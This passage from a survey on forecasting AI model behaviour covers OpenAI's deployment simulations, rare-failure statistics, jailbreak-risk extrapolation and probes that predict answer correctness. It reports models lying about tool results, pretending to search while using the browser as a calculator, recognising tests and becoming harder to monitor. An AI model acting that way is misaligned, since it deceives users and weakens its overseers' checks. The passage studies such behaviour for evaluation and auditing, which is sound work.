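After release, the new model also writes the earlier replies in each conversation, and users may bring it different questions. The real rate therefore depends on the new mix of conversation openings, $P_{\text{new}}(h)$, which nobody knows in advance. The forecast is right if this mix stays the same as before and the simulated software works like the real software. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also simulated several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates.

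The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, including disallowed content, such as hate, and misleading conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The data came from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files.

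### How the forecasts compared with real use

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation after it, and registered new forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind but not made entirely in advance. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the comparison figures, and each correction made their method look less good.

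One comparison was with OpenAI's usual tests, Challenging Prompts, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine categories of disallowed content. Over three changes of model, there were 13 cases in which the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the tests could not indicate a direction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes of this size.

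Evaluators cannot select cases this way before release, because they do not yet know the real change, but they could select cases in which the simulation predicts a large one. In the published figures for the nine categories, the simulation predicted that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. The predicted size could still be far off. For self-harm, the simulated rate fell more than fivefold between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the real rate fell by about a tenth.

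The simulation can also predict the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
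|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation forecast lying about tools much more accurately, predicting that the rate would triple.

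Across 60 pairs of category and model, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

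The registered test compared the simulation with that assumption directly. If a behaviour occurs in $K$ of $N$ real replies, a forecast of $p$ receives the score

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score means that the forecast gave the real count a higher probability. The simulation scored better than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the study does not support the claim that the simulation forecasts better. Its worse score on fabricated facts cancelled its large gain on lying about tools, and it also scored worse on calculator hacking.

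The simulation's error was smaller than that of a no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. Selecting categories this way favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in every category selected. But the main reason to make a forecast before release is to warn developers that a problem is about to grow, and a no-change forecast can never do that.

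The simulation estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories. The researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The comparison also favoured the simulation, because the researchers converted the prompts' scores into rates by fitting a line with two free parameters to only three earlier models. OpenAI warns in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with that model, that error rates on such prompts do not represent average use.

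### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

The researchers divided the error into two parts by running the simulation again after release. Let $F$ be the forecast for GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.2's conversations, $G$ the rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from its own conversations in the same simulation, and $R$ the real rate. Then

$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{G} \times \frac{G}{R}$$

The ratio $F/G$ isolates the effect of changed conversations, because $F$ and $G$ share the same model and simulation. The ratio $G/R$ isolates differences between the simulation and the real product. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed that software.

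A developer can check the simulation's fidelity before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model. For harassment, this gave a simulated rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion would have given about 54 instead of 36.5, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so one earlier model is not enough to establish that the bias is stable.

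The small effect of changed conversations may not hold for other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart, and the researchers warn that their results provide little evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model could suddenly run a user's computer, for example, it would receive requests that nobody had made before. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for the typical category this variation was greater than the change from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, which they did not do for these forecasts.

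### Recognition and simulated tools

To measure how much replayed conversations look like tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or a test. It classified as tests 5.4% of its real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated replays, and at least 98.9% of the examples in each traditional evaluation. The researchers also searched its reasoning for mentions of how people were overseeing it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of examples from two groups of alignment tests. On three such measures, the rate in simulated replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

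Simulating an agent is harder because its next step depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. The simulation cannot give an unreleased model access to the live systems either, since the model might cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. The researchers therefore had a second language model invent the results of the agent's actions, and gave it four kinds of help:

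- the original agent's final turn, so that it could return the same results for the same actions
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool requests and results
- permission to read from network services, but not to change them

They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff. GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, it picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Ahlqvist and colleagues' simulations fell far short of this rate, but they had no recorded final turn to copy from. GPT-5.4 produced the simulated results and judged them, so a stronger or different judge might still spot the difference.

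When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with these tools, it misbehaved at close to its real rates. This checks how faithful the simulation is for a model already in use. For GPT-5.5, the study gives only a forecast of more misbehaviour in most categories.

### Who can check the forecasts

OpenAI's researchers tested OpenAI's models on private data and graded the results with an OpenAI model. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but failures that the grader misses both times would not show up as forecast error. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the rate measured after release will both be half what they should be, and the forecast will look accurate. An outside group could test for this by having people grade a random sample of replies, if OpenAI gave it access.

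To judge misleading conduct, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If measured misbehaviour falls between two such models, part of the drop could be because the grader can detect less of it.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access. The researchers had three models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader raised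 the error for misleading conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat may be less useful for forecasting the behaviour of other companies' models, since its users were talking to ChatGPT.

No independent replication of the forecasts seems to have appeared yet. OpenAI has continued to use the method, and its system card for GPT-5.6 includes forecasts for ChatGPT and for use inside the company. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result compares two models in simulation and needs the same check against real use as the earlier forecasts.

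### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures are too rare to occur in any test of affordable size. The calculation used for the sampled hospitals also gives a 95% upper limit on the probability $p$ of a failure after $N$ independent trials without one:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a test of n independent conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a million conversations without a failure, the limit is three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a billion conversations a day.

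A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a small chance of appearing in a test of one million:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Estimates just above that level are also very uncertain. For example, the forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three cases in 200,000 conversations, but the real rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

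The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that the evaluator notices every failure. A million replies to 10,000 prompts count as a million trials for a failure that can occur at random on any prompt, but as only 10,000 trials for a failure that only certain prompts trigger. In the second case, up to three prompts in 10,000 could still trigger the failure. If a grader detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles to $6/N$.

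Evaluators can learn about rare failures with fewer trials by testing risky conversations more often and then reweighting the results. This requires knowing how common such conversations are, and it misses any failure in conversations that nobody thought risky. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method that estimates probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but the method creates unsafe versions of the model by changing its activations, so it is not black-box.

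### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model may refuse a dangerous request in a test and answer the same request on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this variation to forecast failures that have not occurred yet. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Even low probabilities matter at scale. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

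The method concentrates on the riskiest queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$ it follows

$$-\log Q(n) = C\, n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $k$. They estimate the constants from the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the curve to larger $n$. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold:

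| Number of queries $n$ | Exponent | Expected probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The curve comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

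The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the riskiest among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error was about 50-fold. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, was off by about 250-fold on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

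Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which requires the model's output probabilities. An evaluator who sees only text has to sample each query many times. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually with 100 replies per query. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. But a query that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will almost always show no successes in 100 replies.

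The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments met this assumption by drawing both from the same pool. People who try to misuse a model change their approach when an attempt fails, which could make their later queries riskier than the curve predicts. The researchers also extended the curve by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. Most of them worked at Anthropic and tested its Claude models, so this is another case of a developer assessing its own systems.

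### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Developers cannot predict how a model will do on a task nobody has given it by replaying conversations. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to predict this from what the task requires. They wrote instructions for rating any question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

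Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the ratings and a score for how hard the answer was to guess. The program needed nothing from the model except its answers, so an outside evaluator could do the same.

The ratings explain why scores on supposedly similar tests can differ so much. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B correctly answered 90.5% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K, but only 13.3% of the olympiad questions in the harder half of OlymMATH. The researchers rated its quantitative reasoning at 4.5, meaning it would solve about half the questions at that level. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while some of the olympiad questions require level 4 or 5.

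The researchers tested predictions outside the original distribution by leaving whole tasks or benchmarks out of the program's training data. They compared the program with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with another program that used numerical summaries of the question's words. The table shows each predictor's AUC for telling questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, averaged over the 15 models and weighted towards the more accurate ones.

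| Questions to predict | Rated demands | Trained language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The rated demands had no advantage on familiar tasks but predicted better on unfamiliar ones. The AUC of the word summaries fell below 0.5 on new benchmarks, worse than guessing, which suggests that the program had learned shortcuts specific to the old ones. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes the gain in AUC over the trained language model as marginal and the gain in calibration as more important. On new tasks, the probabilities based on demands differed from the real success rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the language model.

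On new benchmarks, the predictions worsened more for some models than for others. In the preprint of the same work, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model. They think the main reason is that many benchmarks contain combinations of demands that the others lack. There were also too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. They expect wider coverage to restore the accuracy but have not shown this. Today's models are far stronger than any of the 15 in the study, so the shortage of hard questions is now a bigger problem.

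Other researchers can test this method more easily than OpenAI's method because its rating instructions and software are public. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ratings for a new purpose, predicting the risk of a bad answer before the model responds, but does not replicate the original results. The 18 scales measure only what a task requires. A question that is easy on all of them can still lead a model to lie about a tool or flatter a user, and Zhou and colleagues encourage others to add scales for such tendencies.

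## Whether access to internals improves the predictions

Zhou and colleagues' program predicts whether a model will succeed from the model's past answers and the demands of each question. A developer, or an auditor with white-box access, can also use the model's activations. Researchers have compared the two sources of evidence on a narrower problem than forecasting a failure rate, in which the predictor judges whether an answer the model has already given is right. They again measure the predictor's success by the AUC.

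### Locating the variable behind an answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start with cases that a model gets right and look for the internal variables that cause its answers. They then check whether the model computes the same variables in unfamiliar cases. They mainly use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

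In one task, the model reads text such as "Ann and Bob were working at the school. Bob decided to give a book to" and must output the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had suggested that models solve this by computing an intermediate variable $V$, which records whether that name came first or second. In this example, $V$ is "first" and the answer is Ann.

To locate $V$, the researchers ran the model on two sentences, a base and a source, and copied part of the source's activations into the base run:

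$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and word, and $P$ keeps only certain directions in it, called a *subspace*. Suppose the base sentence mentions Carol and then Dan, and repeats Carol, so the answer is Dan. If the subspace contains $V$, copying "first" from the sentence about Ann and Bob changes the answer to Carol. Training adjusts $P$ until as many swaps as possible have the expected effect. Each swap is an intervention, like moving the pill in the maze, but on a variable inside the model.

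Huang and colleagues used the subspace to predict correctness in two ways. The first, *counterfactual simulation*, copies $V$ from a new sentence into runs on several sentences that the model answered correctly. If the model answered Ann, each of these runs should produce the name that came first in its sentence. The score is the share of runs that do. A low score suggests that the model did not reach its answer in the usual way, so the answer is more likely to be wrong.

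*Value probing* avoids the extra runs. It trains a classifier to infer $V$ from the subspace, using only cases the model got right, and takes the probability of the most likely value as the score:

$$s = \max_v P(V = v \mid Ph)$$

Both scores measure how clearly the model computed $V$. If it clearly computed the wrong value and answered accordingly, both scores could be high.

### Results on altered prompts

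The other four tasks were to decide whether a price lies in a given range (PriceTag), name a city's country (RAVEL), answer multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked where a passage comes from (UnlearnHP). For each task, the researchers made two changes that should not affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy.

The table shows the AUC before and after one change per task. Confidence is based on the probability the model gave to its own output. The ordinary probe is a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, using activations at the end of the prompt. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, the table gives the better variant in each case.

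| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated names, now Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| PriceTag, different currency symbol | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| RAVEL, example cities all in Suriname | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
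| UnlearnHP, reworded question | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks before the changes but lost on all five after them. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was less reliable, with an AUC of 0.777 for the new currency symbol but only 0.611 for the Chinese names.

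The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence grew with the shift. The altered RAVEL prompts gave the model two example cities from one country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both had an AUC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The AUC of confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

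The gains were smaller where researchers knew less about how the model solves the task. MMLU questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share little except the multiple-choice format. On UnlearnHP, the lead of 0.033 over confidence was smaller than the variation between samples. The changes left the basic task intact, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a task whose intermediate variables nobody has identified.

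Most of a predictor's alarms can be false even when its AUC is high. With the new currency symbol, the model was still right 91% of the time. A predictor that flagged 80% of the model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones would flag 7.2 wrong and 18.2 right answers in every hundred, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct.

### Getting more from the outputs

An evaluator without access to internals can do better than relying on confidence alone. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model roughly 50 follow-up questions after each answer, such as whether it thought the answer was correct. They trained a linear predictor on the model's probabilities of answering "yes", together with direct measures of confidence.

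They then trained predictors for Llama 3 70B on one set of questions and tested them on another. When trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, the follow-up method had an AUC of 0.896, while a predictor that used the model's hidden state had 0.490, no better than guessing. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 0.793 and 0.497. In that case, however, a single question about confidence did almost as well as the full set of follow-up questions, with an AUC of 0.782.

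These results seem to contradict those of Huang and colleagues, but the internal method here was an ordinary probe, which also did badly on Huang and colleagues' altered prompts. Neither study tested the other's best method, so it remains unclear whether causal variables would predict better than a long series of follow-up questions.

Answer probabilities are a limited form of internal access, which Casper and colleagues call *grey-box*. An evaluator who sees only text can estimate them by repeating each question and counting the answers. When Sam and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, the AUC fell by less than 0.02. They could also distinguish models of different sizes by their follow-up answers, often almost perfectly. An auditor could use this to check that a provider has not replaced the tested model with a cheaper one.

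### Judging code in another language

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the causal methods to programming. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten solutions to each problem and judged each solution with a single "Yes" or "No". These verdicts were 57% to 74% accurate, with right and wrong programs weighted equally. The researchers trained the predictors to tell which verdicts were right, using programs in Python, C++ or Java, and tested them on different problems in the same language or another one.

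| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method in a new language by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). The learned subspace had only six dimensions, but random subspaces of the same size did much worse, so its small size does not explain the gain. For gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly beat the best alternative, though all three internal methods scored well above confidence.

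Prediction was harder when the benchmark changed. LiveCodeBench consists of programming puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. When the researchers trained predictors on the puzzles and tested them on the practical tasks, the three internal methods had AUCs of 0.453 to 0.485 for Qwen3-Coder, which is worse than guessing, and confidence had an AUC of 0.552. In the other direction, the causal methods had AUCs of 0.680 and 0.695, close to the 0.669 for confidence.

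Finding a variable that controls the verdict did not guarantee good predictions. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but value probing in those layers had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. Huang and colleagues also found that some early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. An evaluator therefore has to validate a predictor under shift whether it uses internals or outputs.

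Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the program was correct. In a new language, the causal methods beat confidence by about 0.05 for Qwen3-Coder but did not significantly beat it for gpt-oss. Much of the signal came from recognising hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder in familiar languages, a probe applied before the model had written any code had an AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for one applied when the model judged the finished program. When the methods ranked solutions to the same problem in a new language, their AUCs were only 0.58 to 0.64. Such a predictor can help decide which problems need more testing, but it is poor at choosing among solutions. Someone without access to internals may get part of the same information by rating the demands of each problem.

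### Whether black-box audits suffice

Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals also makes failures easier to find. An auditor with the weights can calculate how to change an input to make a failure more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor can also train the model further on a few harmful examples, which may bring back abilities that the developer had trained it not to show. Developers who know the tests in advance can change a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

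Casper and colleagues also argue that internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, which outputs rarely can. They give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against such pandering than a set of unbiased replies. In practice, this test may often be inconclusive, because the wrong kind of classifier may miss information that is present, and a capable model may represent the user's politics without pandering. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled up thorough analyses of how networks perform simple tasks.

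*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but does not claim it is enough for every purpose. It argues that, because of underspecification, an auditor cannot tell what a system does from its training data, training procedure or architecture alone. Outputs come directly from the system under audit, and auditors can use the same test on systems with different designs. This argument does not count against giving auditors access to the weights, which would let them run every black-box test as well as others.

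The paper also accepts that outputs reveal little about a developer's decisions. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had seen the objective could have asked about it earlier. Casper and colleagues call access to such information *outside-the-box* access and want auditors to have it as well as access to the weights. To prevent leaks, they suggest letting auditors run analyses without copying the model, or having them work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

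Both positions allow that some audits need more than queries, but auditors still need outputs to interpret internal evidence. Huang and colleagues checked their predictions against the model's answers, and Campos and colleagues ran the programs. If an internal measure indicates danger but the model behaves safely in every relevant case, the measure is wrong. An auditor can use a suspicious internal pattern to choose the next test, but should be slow to treat it as proof of a failure.

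### Limits that internal access can and cannot lift

Access to the weights removes the obstacle that Moore's theorem poses for finite experiments, because the weights and the surrounding software together determine the probability of every response to every input. But there are far too many inputs to check one by one, so a guarantee would require a proof about whole classes of inputs or a much better understanding of the model.

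Internal access could also help where behaviour is ambiguous. For example, an evaluator might find and change the cow classifier's internal representation of the background. Internal evidence about an agent's world model could narrow the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derived from behaviour alone. Activations may also reveal that a model has recognised a test even if its output doesn't mention it. All these uses require researchers to identify the right internal variable, which they have done mainly for simple tasks.

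When a model fails at random on a known prompt, its output probabilities can replace thousands of repeated trials, at least if the failure is a specific sentence. The probabilities do not show how often users will send such a prompt. Even if the weights gave the exact failure rates for type A and type B cases in the earlier example, the overall rate would still depend on the unknown share of type B. The weights also cannot show that a tax reform has changed the right answer, or that patients will leave out an important symptom. OpenAI had full access to its own models, but it still made a large error on calculator hacking and released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

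Once real inputs arrive, an operator can use internal predictors to score each answer and send doubtful ones to a human for checking. The operator does not need to know the mix of inputs in advance, but must test the predictor on a sample of those inputs with known right answers, because the probes that worked on programming puzzles did worse than guessing on practical tasks.
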